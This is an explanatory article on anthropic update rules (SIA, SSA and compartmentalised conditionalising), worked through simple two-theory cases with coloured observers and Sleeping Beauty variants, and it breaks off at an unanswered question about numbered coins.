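# Testing anthropic update rules on simple two-theory cases

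## What are the two-theory tests, and what is an update rule?

An anthropic update rule is a method for revising belief in a theory when the rival theories differ over how many observers exist. Cosmologists need such a rule because some physical theories imply a single universe and others imply a great many, and everyone who compares those theories does so from inside one universe. Philosophers face the same problem in puzzles about memory loss, duplication and the future size of the human race. Several rules have been proposed, but their results can differ by enormous factors, and none is generally accepted. One way to compare the rules is to apply them to invented cases small enough to check by hand.

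The basic case has two theories. Under the coin theory, there is exactly one observer, and a fair coin decides whether she sees red or green. Under the many-observer theory, there are ten observers. In some variants all ten see red, in others only some do, and in others each observer's color depends on her own coin flip. The two theories are equally probable beforehand. Knowing all this, you open your eyes and see red. The question is how probable the coin theory is now.

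### Why ordinary conditionalising leaves the question open

Probability theory has a standard method for questions of this shape, called conditionalising. Take each theory's prior, meaning its probability before the evidence. Multiply it by the probability that the evidence would turn up if the theory were true, which statisticians call the likelihood. Then rescale the results so that they sum to one. The rescaled numbers are the posteriors. With two theories it is often easier to work in odds, the ratio of one probability to the other:

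posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, at odds of 1:1, and you watch it land heads. Heads has probability 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads, so the odds become 1:2 and the probability that the coin is fair drops to 1/3.

The method needs a likelihood for the evidence, and the red observation has one only if the evidence is that someone sees red. The coin theory then gives it probability 1/2, and a many-observer theory on which all ten see red gives it probability 1. But you also know that you see red, and neither theory assigns a probability to that. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, makes this distinction mathematically, using an outside observer, who exists whatever the experiment's outcome, and inside observers, whose existence depends on it. The outside observer can assign a probability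 to the event that some inside observer sees a given colour, but "*I* see the colour" is in general not such an event, because it depends on which inside observer I am, and there is no such fact from the outside.

Under the coin theory, the one observer has a 1/2 chance of seeing red. Concluding that you had the same chance assumes that you were bound to be her. The theory includes a coin and an observer, but no chance process that settles whether you exist at all. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell, 2022) illustrates this with three cards marked zero, one and two. Someone draws a card at random, and its number fixes how many people there will be. Each outcome clearly has prior probability 1/3, but nothing in the story fixes a probability for "there is exactly one person, and it is me".

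Naming your own universe does not settle the prior probability that it contains life. Isaacs and colleagues imagine universes with numbers stamped on the outside, where the inhabitants cannot read them. Suppose Universe One has a 1/10 chance of containing life, as does Universe Two if it exists. An inhabitant who names his own universe Alpha cannot infer that "Alpha contains life" had prior probability 1/10, even if Alpha is Universe One, because he does not know that it is, and because the probability depends on how he assigned the name. For example, suppose "Beta" refers to Universe One if that universe has life or is the only one, and to Universe Two otherwise. If there are two universes, "Beta contains life" has probability 19/100, the chance that at least one of them has life, even though Beta may well be Universe One, whose own chance is 1/10.

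Conditionalising itself raises a further difficulty because it makes certainty permanent, as Meacham (2008) points out in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*. Someone who watches a reliable clock is certain at nine that it is nine, but she should not still be certain of that a minute later. The usual repair is to work out beliefs afresh each time from a fixed prior and all of one's present evidence. There are still two ways to do this, and either could equally be called conditionalising. In Meacham's example, a subject thinks she may be in world A or world B, and each world has two positions that might be hers. She gives each position probability 1/4, then learns that she is not in one of the A positions. If she conditionalises on worlds, A stays at 1/2 because both worlds remain possible. If she conditionalises on positions, the three that remain get 1/3 each, so A falls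 to 1/3. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says it is widely agreed that conditionalising is inadequate for beliefs about one's own place in the world, but that there is no agreement on a replacement.

### Worlds, centres and evidence

A possible world is a complete way that things might be, described from the outside. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, compares possible worlds to maps. Some beliefs are about which map is correct, and others are about where you are on it. A centre is a position on the map, meaning a particular observer at a particular time in a possible world. A theory is usually a set of worlds. The coin theory contains two worlds, each with half of the theory's probability. One has a single observer, who sees red, and the other has a single observer, who sees green.

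Evidence is likewise either qualitative or self-locating. Qualitative evidence is about what the world contains, such as "someone sees red", while self-locating evidence is about you, such as "I see red". A centre is live if it fits all of your evidence and dead otherwise. Once you have seen red, the centre in the coin theory's red world is live and the centre in its green world is dead.

Isaacs and colleagues treat the prior as a measure of how much support each world has in the absence of all evidence. No one has ever held this prior as a belief, because it has to leave open whether there are any observers, and no one has ever been in a position to do that. A test case stipulates the prior, which for now covers only worlds. An update rule takes this prior and the set of live centres and returns a posterior for every world.

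### The rules as procedures and as formulas

Three of the rules share a recipe, which Isaacs and colleagues lay out in matching steps:

1. Assign a probability to each centre, on the basis of its world's prior.
2. Set every dead centre to zero.
3. Rescale so that everything sums to one.

The three rules differ only in the first step, where they assign each world's prior to its centres. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), every centre receives the whole prior of its world, so the prior of a world with three centres is counted three times until the rescaling. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), all the centres of a world share its prior equally, and the shares of dead centres are then lost. Under compartmentalised conditionalising (CC), only the live centres share the prior, so a world with any live centre keeps all of it.

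CC is one of the observer-existence rules, which depend only on whether a world contains at least one observer of a stated kind, not on how many it contains. The simplest of these rules does not depend on what the observers see. It sets the probability of every world without observers to zero and rescales the priors of the remaining worlds so that they sum to one.

Each procedure boils down to a single number per world, the confirmation factor, by which the rule multiplies the world's prior before the rescaling.

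| Rule | Confirmation factor of a world | Confirmation factor of a theory |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | number of live centres | expected number of live centres |
| SSA | live centres divided by all centres in the reference class (0 if there are none) | expected value of that proportion |
| CC | 1 if there is a live centre, otherwise 0 | probability of at least one live centre |
| Thinnest observer-existence rule | 1 if there is an observer, otherwise 0 | probability of at least one observer |

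The last column follows from the middle one. A theory's unscaled posterior is the sum of prior times factor over the worlds in the theory. Each world's prior is the theory's prior times the probability of that world given the theory, so the sum equals the theory's prior times the average factor. The coin theory gives probability 1/2 to a world with one live centre out of one and 1/2 to a world with no live centre. SIA, SSA and CC therefore all give the coin theory a factor of 1/2 when you see red, so any disagreement among them in the basic case must come from the many-observer theory.

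The reference class in the SSA row is the set of observers of which the rule treats you as a random member. Bostrom (2002) shows why it matters in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it makes one man, with a black beard. On heads it makes two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You find that your beard is black. SSA gives tails a factor of 1 and heads a factor of 1/2, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3. If the machine makes a rock instead of the white-bearded man, tails stays at 1/2, because a rock is not an observer and the proportion of observers with black beards is 1 either way. Rocks are easy to exclude, but Bostrom finds it much less clear what to do with a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. This question doesn't arise for SIA and CC, since their factors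 don't depend on the number of dead centres.

Bostrom coined the names "self-sampling assumption" and "self-indication assumption", though he used them a little differently. His self-sampling assumption was the general idea of reasoning as if you were a random member of a class of observers, called the reference class. His self-indication assumption was an optional addition, on which your existence favours theories with many observers. The addition multiplies each world's weight by its number of observers. Since (live ÷ all) × all = live, the two assumptions together give the factor the table lists under SIA. The multiplication also cancels the reference class if both assumptions use the same one.

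CC came out of computer science. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004), Halpern applied a framework that he and Mark Tuttle had published in 1993, for agents who may not know what time it is, to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. In the Halpern and Tuttle approach, each possible history keeps its probability and divides it among the moments she cannot tell apart, so heads stays at 1/2. The 1993 version did not divide the probability among the moments. Halpern compared this approach with a procedure he named after the philosopher Adam Elga, which gives each moment the full probability of its history, as SIA does, so heads gets 1/3. He proved that the two procedures agree exactly when every history still in play contains the same number of indistinguishable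 moments. In terms of centres, a test can separate CC from SIA only if the surviving worlds differ in their number of live centres.

Meacham gave CC its name in 2008. His version divides a world's probability among its live centres in proportion to their priors, which need not be equal. This division affects how confident you are about where you are in a world, but not the world's probability. The thinnest rule corresponds to Barlow's principle that an observer who has not yet looked at any colour should assign worlds their objective probabilities, conditional on at least one observer existing.

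### Three worlds and a black room

Isaacs and colleagues work through a case with three worlds, each with prior probability 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room and know nothing else about your position.

| Rule | Factors of worlds 1, 2, 3 | Posterior of world 1 | Posterior of world 2 | Posterior of world 3 |
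|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1, 0, 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| SSA | 1, 0, 2/3 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Thinnest rule | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the SSA row, world 1's only centre starts with 1/3, and world 3's three centres start with 1/9 each. Once the white-room centre drops to zero, world 3 keeps 2/9. The ratio of 1/3 to 2/9 is 3:2, so world 1 gets 3/5 and world 3 gets 2/5. The thinnest rule leaves world 2 at 1/3, although you can see that you are not in it, so it can only be a rule for someone who knows that observers exist and has not looked at the walls.

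In an appendix, Isaacs and colleagues trace the disagreement among the other three rules to the missing likelihood. They add to each world a null centre, which represents the possibility that you are nobody in that world. Each rule then becomes a prior over centres, followed by ordinary conditionalising. Under SSA, you are certain to be someone in any inhabited world, so "I am in a black room" has likelihood 1 in world 1 and 2/3 in world 3. Under SIA, each person in any of the worlds has the same 1/3 chance of being you, where three is the population of the largest world. The likelihoods are then 1/3 in world 1 and 2/3 in world 3, and in world 1 you had a 2/3 chance of being nobody. CC splits each world's probability evenly between the two kinds of evidence, black and white, and assigns the share of any colour that nobody sees to the null centre. The likelihood is therefore 1/2 in both worlds.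 Choosing among the rules thus means choosing how likely you were, given that a world is actual, to be someone in it and to occupy each position.

### What a test of this kind can show

Small cases let one change a single feature and see which posteriors change. Adding a second person in a white room to world 3 lowers SSA's factor for that world from 2/3 to 1/2 and raises world 1's posterior to 2/3, while the SIA and CC posteriors stay the same. Adding the extra person in a black room instead raises world 3's posterior from 2/3 to 3/4 under SIA and from 2/5 to 3/7 under SSA, but leaves it at 1/2 under CC. The CC posterior shifts only if it is uncertain whether anyone is in a black room. If a fair coin decides whether world 3's two black-room people both exist or neither does, the world's factor under CC halves and world 1's posterior rises to 2/3. This part of a test is arithmetic and not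 open to reasonable dispute.

Deciding whether the feature *should* count as evidence takes judgement, and some cases take more than others. In Bostrom's easiest case, a dungeon holds a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in red ones. Most people he asked said a prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. SIA, SSA and CC all give that figure, so the case doesn't help us choose between them. The rules give different answers when the theories disagree about the population, but people's intuitions are shakier in those cases. Isaacs and colleagues think all the precise rules they know of face very serious objections, and they warn that unhappiness with SIA's preference for populous worlds should not be decisive. An odd verdict counts more against a rule when we can trace it to a feature that plainly has no bearing on which theory is true.

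The tests use equal priors only for convenience, since a confirmation factor does not depend on the starting odds. In the three-world case, SIA doubles the odds of world 3 against world 1 whether they began at 1:1 or at 1:1000. The restriction to finite numbers matters more, because counts and proportions may have no definite value in a world with infinitely many centres. Cosmologists who work with infinite universes face the separate task of finding weights that have definite values, which is called the measure problem.

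## What does each rule say when you see red?

In the basic case CC, SIA and SSA all give the coin theory a factor of 1/2, so each verdict depends on one more number, the factor that the rule gives the many-observer theory. Call it f. The equal priors cancel, and

posterior of the many-observer theory = f ÷ (f + 1/2)

That gives odds of 2f to 1 in favour of the many-observer theory. Its probability stays the same if f is 1/2, rises if f is larger and falls if f is smaller. The variants below differ only in how the ten observers get their colours.

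### Five ways to colour ten observers

Suppose first that all ten observers see red. There are ten live centres, so SIA's factor is 10. The odds are 10 to 1/2, or 20:1, and the probability of the many-observer theory rises to 20/21, about 95%. Under SSA, all ten centres are live, so the factor is 10/10 = 1, the odds are 2:1 and the posterior is 2/3. CC gives the same factor and posterior as SSA, because the theory guarantees that someone sees red. These 2:1 odds are the same as for the two-headed coin, and SIA's odds are ten times higher.

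In the next case, five observers see red and five see green. Under SIA, the five live centres give the many-observer theory odds of 10:1 and a posterior of 10/11. Under SSA, its factor is 5/10, the same as the coin theory's, so its probability stays at 1/2. Under CC, its factor is still 1 because someone is certain to see red, so its posterior remains 2/3. Changing five observers from red to green therefore halves the factor under SIA and SSA but leaves it unchanged under CC.

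If only one observer sees red and nine see green, SIA's factor falls to 1 and SSA's to 1/10, while CC's remains 1. The odds for the many-observer theory are 2:1 under SIA and CC, a posterior of 2/3, but 1:5 under SSA, a posterior of 1/6. SSA counts red as evidence against the many-observer theory because red has probability 1/10 under that theory and 1/2 under the coin theory. SIA and CC agree because no world consistent with the evidence has more than one observer who sees red. Barlow proves more generally that if no two observers can ever see the same colour, the SIA posterior equals the ordinary conditional probability given that someone sees your colour. In this variant the condition holds for red but not for green, and SIA and CC give different posteriors if you see green.

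In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, Aaronson works through a case he credits to Bostrom, which is similar to the one-red variant but smaller. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes two people, one with red hair and one with green, and on tails he makes only one person, with red hair. You look in the mirror and see red hair. Someone in the audience put heads at 1/2 because a red-haired person exists either way, which is CC's reasoning. SSA gives 1/3, since on heads you had only a half chance of being the redhead. Aaronson then uses SIA to get back to 1/2, because under SIA you were twice as likely to exist in a world with twice as many people, which exactly offsets the half chance.

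In Aaronson's case the lone person is certain to have red hair. If a second coin decided her hair colour, as in the coin theory, the factor for tails would halve. The probability of heads would then rise to 2/3 under SIA and CC and to 1/2 under SSA. Adding eight more green-haired people on heads would lower it to 1/6 under SSA and leave it at 2/3 under SIA and CC. These are the figures for the one-red variant.

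In the fourth variant, each of the ten observers tosses her own coin. The number who see red can be anything from zero to ten, so the factors are averages. The expected number of live centres is 5, which gives a posterior of 10/11 under SIA, and the expected proportion is 1/2, which gives 1/2 under SSA. Both posteriors are the same as in the even split. For CC, ten coins can land in 1,024 equally probable ways, and only one of them has no red. The factor is therefore 1023/1024 and the posterior is 1023/1535, or about 0.666, just short of 2/3.

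This variant also makes it easy to change the number of observers, N. The posteriors of the many-observer theory are then:

| Number of observers | CC | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/11 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | about 0.666 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 | about 0.667 | 1000/1001 | 1/2 |

With one observer, the many-observer theory is the same as the coin theory, and all three rules correctly leave its probability at 1/2. Isaacs and colleagues describe the case with two observers, where CC lowers the probability of being the only person from 1/2 to 2/5, however your coin lands. Under CC, most of the change comes from the first few observers, because a few coins make it almost certain that at least one lands red, and further observers add very little. Under SIA, the odds in favor of the many-observer theory keep growing in proportion to N.

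Isaacs and colleagues also give a formula that covers colours of any rarity. Suppose each observer independently has a chance q of seeing the colour you saw. Compared with a theory that has one such observer, a theory with n of them has its odds multiplied by n under SIA, by 1 under SSA, and by

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) ÷ q

under CC. In one of their examples, the rival theories posit one universe and four universes. Each universe holds one person, in a room that is equally likely to be black, white, red or green, and you find yourself in a black room. CC multiplies the odds of four universes by about 2.7 and SIA multiplies them by 4. If the rooms came in only two colours, CC's multiplier would drop to about 1.9. So under CC the strength of the evidence depends on how rare your colour is, and for a very rare colour the multiplier approaches n, the same as SIA's.

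In the last variant, a single coin sets the colour for all ten observers. The many-observer theory now consists of two equally probable worlds, one in which all ten see red and one in which all ten see green. SIA's factor is half of ten, or 5, and SSA's is half of one, or 1/2, so they again give 10/11 and 1/2. CC's factor is 1/2, because there is an even chance that nobody sees red, and its posterior drops to 1/2. Each observer is as likely to see red as she was with her own coin, but there is now one chance for red to appear instead of ten. SIA and SSA are unaffected because they depend here only on averages, which are the same either way.

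Here are the posteriors of the many-observer theory for all five variants, along with a control in which all ten see green:

| What the ten observers see | CC | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten see red | 2/3 | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Five red, five green | 2/3 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| One red, nine green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | about 0.666 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| One coin sets the colour for all ten | 1/2 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
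| All ten see green (control) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Except in the control, the odds under SIA are always ten times the odds under SSA. In the first row, for instance, they are 20:1 under SIA and 2:1 under SSA, and in the third they are 2:1 and 1:5. This is because the number of live centres is the proportion of centres that are live multiplied by the population, and in every variant the population is ten under one theory and one under the other. Recolouring the observers therefore cannot make SIA and SSA agree unless it rules out the many-observer theory.

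### The all-green control

If the many-observer theory implies that everyone sees green, then seeing red refutes it. No centre in any of its worlds is live. SIA uses the number of live centres, SSA uses their proportion and CC uses whether a world has any, so all three give the theory a factor of 0 and the coin theory a posterior of 1.

The minimal observer-existence rule fails this test, as it did in the black room. Every world in both theories contains an observer, so the probability of the many-observer theory stays at 1/2, here and in the other five variants. The rule therefore needs a second step that uses what you see. The smallest such step, which turns the rule into CC, is to remove every world in which nobody sees your colour and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

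### Before you look and after

The posteriors so far combine two pieces of evidence, that you exist and that you see red. To separate them, suppose you know the set-up but have not yet opened your eyes. You might be any of the observers, so every centre is live. The coin theory has one live centre in each of its worlds and gets a factor of 1 under all three rules. The many-observer theory gets a factor of 10 under SIA and 1 under SSA and CC. Before you look, the many-observer theory therefore has probability 10/11 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA and CC. These figures are the same in every variant because you have not yet seen a colour.

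In the even split, SIA gives the many-observer theory a probability of 10/11 both before and after you see red, and SSA gives it 1/2 both times. Red is therefore neutral evidence under both rules, and SIA's preference for the many-observer theory comes entirely from your existence. CC raises the theory's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. It would do the same if you saw green, because the theory guarantees that someone sees each color.

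In the other variants too, SIA and SSA agree on how much seeing red changes the odds. When all ten observers see red, your observation doubles the odds of the many-observer theory, from 10:1 to 20:1 under SIA and from 1:1 to 2:1 under SSA. When only one of the ten sees red, it divides those odds by five, from 10:1 to 2:1 under SIA and from 1:1 to 1:5 under SSA. The rules disagree about whether the number of observers gave you a reason to favour the larger population before you saw the colour.

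This lets us check whether each rule is consistent with itself. In ordinary probability theory, your current belief must equal the average of the beliefs you would hold after each possible observation, weighted by the chance of that observation. For example, if a doctor would put the probability of an illness at 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, and the two results are equally likely, the probability now must be 50%. The one-red variant is a good test case because, under both SIA and SSA, seeing red and seeing green shift your belief in opposite directions.

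After green, the coin theory's factor is again 1/2. The many-observer theory's factor is 9 under SIA, 9/10 under SSA and 1 under CC, which gives that theory posteriors of 18/19, 9/14 and 2/3 respectively.

| Rule | Before looking | After red | After green | Chance of red | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10/11 | 2/3 | 18/19 | 3/22 | 10/11 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/6 | 9/14 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
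| CC | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | any value | 2/3 |

Under SSA, the chance of red before you look is 1/2 × 1/2 from the coin theory plus 1/2 × 1/10 from the many-observer theory, or 3/10. The average probability of the many-observer theory after you look is then 3/10 × 1/6 + 7/10 × 9/14 = 1/20 + 9/20 = 1/2, which matches its probability before you look. Under SIA, the coin theory has probability 1/11 and the many-observer theory 10/11 before you look, so the chance of red is 1/11 × 1/2 + 10/11 × 1/10 = 3/22. The average is then 3/22 × 2/3 + 19/22 × 18/19 = 2/22 + 18/22 = 10/11, which also matches, so both rules pass the test.

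CC assigns probability 1/2 before looking, but both of its posteriors are 2/3, so their weighted average is 2/3 whatever chance we assign to red. CC therefore violates what Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024), in *Too clever by halving*, call the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle. The principle says that if you would assign probability r to a claim on learning that something is so, and also on learning that it is not so, you should already assign r. They hold that this binds any reasonable person, including someone who denies that learning your own position works like ordinary conditioning. They expect advocates of CC to accept that apparently irrelevant information matters.

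CC works in some cases. When all ten see red, its posterior is 2/3 after red and 0 after green, and with a 3/4 chance of red the average is 1/2, as it should be. When one coin sets the colour for everyone, CC stays at 1/2 throughout. Problems arise when a single world can contain both colours, because "someone sees red" and "someone sees green" are then not mutually exclusive. As Barlow points out for events of this kind, their probabilities can add up to more than one. In the even split, each is 3/4.

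SIA and SSA must satisfy the averaging condition. Isaacs and colleagues showed that each is equivalent to starting with a fixed prior over centres and then conditionalising as usual, which always satisfies the condition. The matching prior for CC depends on how many kinds of evidence observers might have. If we model the two moments separately, there is one kind while everyone's eyes are shut and two once they open, so CC uses a different prior before and after.

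CC can break the averaging condition even when every world has the same number of observers. In Conitzer's (2015) *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Sleeping Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with her memory of Monday erased. The experimenters toss two fair coins and show her one on each day, but she can't tell which coin she is looking at. Before she sees a coin, the probability that the two coins match is 1/2. If she then sees heads, three equally probable worlds remain possible: heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. CC gives each of them 1/3, so the probability of a match falls to 1/3, and by symmetry it also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails. Under SIA, the heads-heads world counts double because it has two live centres, so the probability of a match stays at 1/2. SSA also gives 1/2, because the live proportion is 1 in that world and 1/2 in each of the other two.

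An observation can also tell you which observer you are. The 2016 blog post *What to optimize when guessing right for a higher percentage of people* considers a physical hypothesis X with a 90% prior. There are 100N observers if X is true and 9,900N if it is false, and exactly one of them is special either way. Before an observer knows whether she is the special one, SIA weights each possibility by its population and gives X a probability of only 8.3%. If she then learns that she is, SIA returns X to 90%, because each possibility contains exactly one observer she could be. SSA starts at 90%, and the same discovery raises it to about 99.9%. The discovery multiplies the odds of X by 99 because the special observer is one in 100N if X is true and one in 9,900N if it is false.

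### Numbers, proportions and bare occurrence

SIA weights each theory by the number of observers who see what you see, while SSA weights it by the proportion of observers who do. The proportion alone doesn't tell you how many observers there are in total. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, illustrate this with Alice, who was born in Wales, has spent her life in a jail cell without learning the population of any country, and wants to compare Wales with the United States. In their own method, which matches SSA in this case, the likelihood of her evidence is the number of Welsh people divided by the combined population of the two countries, so it depends only on the Welsh share and not on the size of the combined population. If Alice began by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her Welsh birth raises the probability that Wales is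 the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4.

Brewer and colleagues add that the evidence can still change her view of the total if her prior connects the total with the share. This happens in the one-red variant, where red is rare on the theory with more observers. SSA gives that theory a probability of 1/6 because red is rare on it. The size of the population is not the reason, since SSA leaves the theory at 1/2 in the even split, where the population is just as large.

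CC depends only on whether the colour occurs at all, so among the five variants its result changes noticeably only when one coin sets the colour for everyone.

The variants separate the three pairs of rules as follows:

| Pair | Variants that separate them | Variants that do not |
|---|---|---|
| SIA and SSA | all five | none |
| SIA and CC | all red, even split, separate coins, one coin for all | one red |
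| SSA and CC | even split, one red, separate coins | all red, one coin for all |

The even split and the separate coins are the most useful single tests because each of the three rules gives a different answer in them. The arithmetic does not settle whether numbers or proportions ought to count.

None of the five variants has SIA and SSA agreeing with each other but not with CC. That requires both theories to have the same population. The 2016 blog post includes such a case, in which people on a vast number of planets each run an experiment once that is 99% reliable as a test of X. X starts at 50%, and the total population does not depend on it. If X is true, 99% of people see the first result, and if X is false, 1% do. Suppose you see the first result. Both the number and the proportion of people who see it are 99 times higher if X is true, so SIA and SSA each put X at 99%. The post does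 not discuss CC, but CC would leave X at 50%, because with a trillion observers somebody is practically certain to see the first result whether or not X is true. Now suppose the population would be 99 times larger if X were false, as in the special observer's case. The same number of people would then see the first result either way, so SIA would give 50%, like CC, while SSA would still give 99%.

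## Why does compartmentalised conditionalising favour the many-observer theory whichever colour you see?

In the even split, CC favours the many-observer theory whether you see red or green. This is an unintended consequence of a more attractive idea, that learning where you are in the world should not change your mind about what the world is like.

### The relevance-limiting thesis

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, calls this idea the relevance-limiting thesis and argues that it is false. The thesis is that someone who learns only self-locating information should never change a belief about the world in response. To show its appeal, he imagines a woman at home alone, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. As the film plays, she learns that time has passed, but she was already certain of every experience she would have. Her position has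 changed within each world she considers possible, which seems to give her no reason to shift probability between worlds.

Meacham calls a change of belief purely self-locating if it adds or removes centres without adding or removing any worlds. In his example, two indistinguishable sages, Zorn and Xingu, live on indistinguishable planets, and each knows everything about their world except which sage he is. If one of them learns that he is Zorn, he can rule out a centre but no worlds. CC satisfies the thesis automatically, because it ignores how many live centres a world has.

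In the colour cases, CC therefore uses only the part of your evidence that can rule out worlds, namely that someone sees red. Your being one of the observers who see red does not affect the theories' probabilities.

Meacham defends the thesis, as do Halpern and Tuttle, whose framework CC came from, and Halpern defends it again in a later paper. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) also list Radford Neal, who combines the thesis with a much richer account of what your evidence is. Isaacs and colleagues say that CC has few defenders in physics or philosophy.

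### Three answers to Sleeping Beauty

The thesis has attracted most attention through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes on Monday, and if a coin lands tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes on Monday, and what should it become if someone then tells her the day?

| Answer | Heads on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday | Matching rule |
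|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Adam Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 | SIA |
| Halfer (David Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 | SSA, with her wakings as the reference class |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | CC |

Double-halfers give 1/2 both times. Beauty always knew that she would wake up like this, so waking rules out no world. Learning that it is Monday rules out the Tuesday centre in the tails world but not the tails world itself. This answer is more popular than CC. Button and colleagues list ten authors who recommend it, some of whom, including Bostrom, reach it without using CC.

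Meacham's main argument for CC is that the other two answers have worse consequences. Suppose you give a small probability to a world in which someone keeps building brains in vats, each with exactly your present state of mind. If you reason like Elga, every new brain adds another centre, so your confidence that you are in that world, and that you are one of the brains, approaches certainty.

Lewis's answer goes wrong in the opposite direction. Imagine scientists who create nine such brains every second and destroy them half a second later. Creating the brains leaves the probability of that world unchanged but divides it equally among ten centres, and destroying them then removes nine tenths of it. If your probability that the scientists exist started at 1/2, it would fall to 1/11 after one second and 1/101 after two. You would soon be almost sure that they did not exist, whatever evidence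 you had started with. Under CC, neither story changes the probability of any world, because each world has at least one live centre throughout.

### Why both colours help the larger theory

The two-observer case from Isaacs and colleagues is small enough to list in full. There is an even chance of one person in a black room or two people in separate black rooms. Each person tosses a fair coin and looks at it. These are the probabilities under CC:

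| World | Before you look | If you see heads | If you see tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, heads | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0 |
| One person, tails | 1/4 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Two people, both heads | 1/8 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Two people, one of each | 1/4 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Two people, both tails | 1/8 | 0 | 1/5 |

Whether you see heads or tails, the observation rules out half of the one-person theory's probability but only a quarter of the two-person theory's, so the probability that you are alone drops from 1/2 to 2/5. This happens because the world with one head and one tail keeps its full weight whichever you see. Under SSA that world keeps only half its weight, because only one of its two people sees what you see, and the probability that you are alone stays at 1/2.

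More tosses make the effect stronger. If each person tosses twice and you look at both results, the probability that you are alone falls to 4/11, whatever the results are. With more tosses it approaches 1/3, which is the probability SIA gives from the start. So under CC, you can become more confident that someone else exists just by tossing a coin.

Isaacs and colleagues attribute the effect to the kind of fact people can learn by looking. You can learn this way that there are brown horses, but not that there are no blue horses anywhere. "Someone sees heads" resembles the first fact, and it becomes more probable as more people toss coins. "Nobody sees heads" would be evidence against a large population, but no one inside the world could learn it by looking at a coin. Since CC compares theories only by facts of the first kind, ordinary observations tend to favour the many-observer theory.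 The variant in which a single coin sets everyone's colour is an exception.

Meacham discusses a version of this effect. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, she wakes only once, and a second coin decides the colour of the room. Under CC, her credence in heads is 1/2 until she opens her eyes and then falls to 1/3, whichever colour she sees. Meacham counts this in CC's favour, because a thirder is already at 1/3 before she opens her eyes, when she has learned nothing about the world, whereas a follower of CC waits until she has ruled out a world. This explains when her credence changes, but not why it should fall whichever colour she sees.

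Meacham also gives a skeptical argument against his own rule. Suppose you might have any of n different experiences in the next second. In a normal world you will have just one of them, but in a strange world scientists are building n brains, one for each experience. Whatever you experience will rule out most of the normal worlds but none of the strange ones, so CC multiplies the odds of the strange worlds by n. Meacham replies that this happens only because the example includes just those strange worlds that are certain to match your experience, and that people considering a more ordinary range of possibilities would rule out many strange worlds too. This is a fair reply about brains in vats, but it is less reassuring in cosmology because, as Dorr and Arntzenius point out, cosmologists take seriously many hypotheses on which every possible observation occurs somewhere.

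### What is wrong with a shift you can foresee?

In the even split, CC raises your credence in the many-observer theory from 1/2 to 2/3 whichever colour you see. If 2/3 is the right response to either colour, you have enough information to adopt it before you look. If 1/2 is right before you look, it is hard to see how learning the colour could justify the change.

Titelbaum uses this reasoning against the relevance-limiting thesis. In his version of Sleeping Beauty, a friend leaves a red paper in Beauty's room on one day and a blue paper on the other, rolling a die to decide the order. If she wakes and sees red, her credence in heads falls to 1/3, because she was certain to wake on the red day if the coin landed tails but had only a half chance of doing so if it landed heads. CC gives the same result, and blue has the same effect. Titelbaum concludes that Beauty should already be at 1/3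 before she notices the paper, and therefore also in the original problem, which has no paper. A follower of CC has to reject that last step and say that the paper matters, whichever colour it is.

Titelbaum adds that anything Beauty was not certain would happen on both days can have the same kind of effect as the coloured paper, even a fly buzzing into the room or an experimenter coughing. CC makes her location irrelevant to the coin, but it has the drawback of making such events relevant.

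Defenders of CC can point out that thirders also accept a foreseeable shift. On Sunday a thirder gives heads 1/2, knowing that she will give it 1/3 when she wakes. Button and colleagues answer that the two shifts are different. Their sure-thing principle concerns one person at one time, and does not require today's beliefs to match tomorrow's. On Sunday, no claim would take a thirder to 1/3 both if she learned that it was true and if she learned that it was false. Under CC, someone about to look at a colour would shift to the same new credence whether she learned that she will see red or that she won't.

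They also find that CC treats irrelevant facts unequally. In their example, Beauty is awake on both days and forgets Monday overnight. Experimenters toss each of several numbered coins twice. If a coin's first toss is heads, its number appears on her screen on one of the two days, chosen by the second toss. If the first toss is tails, the number never appears. Today Beauty does not see number 1. How probable is it that coin 1's first toss was heads?

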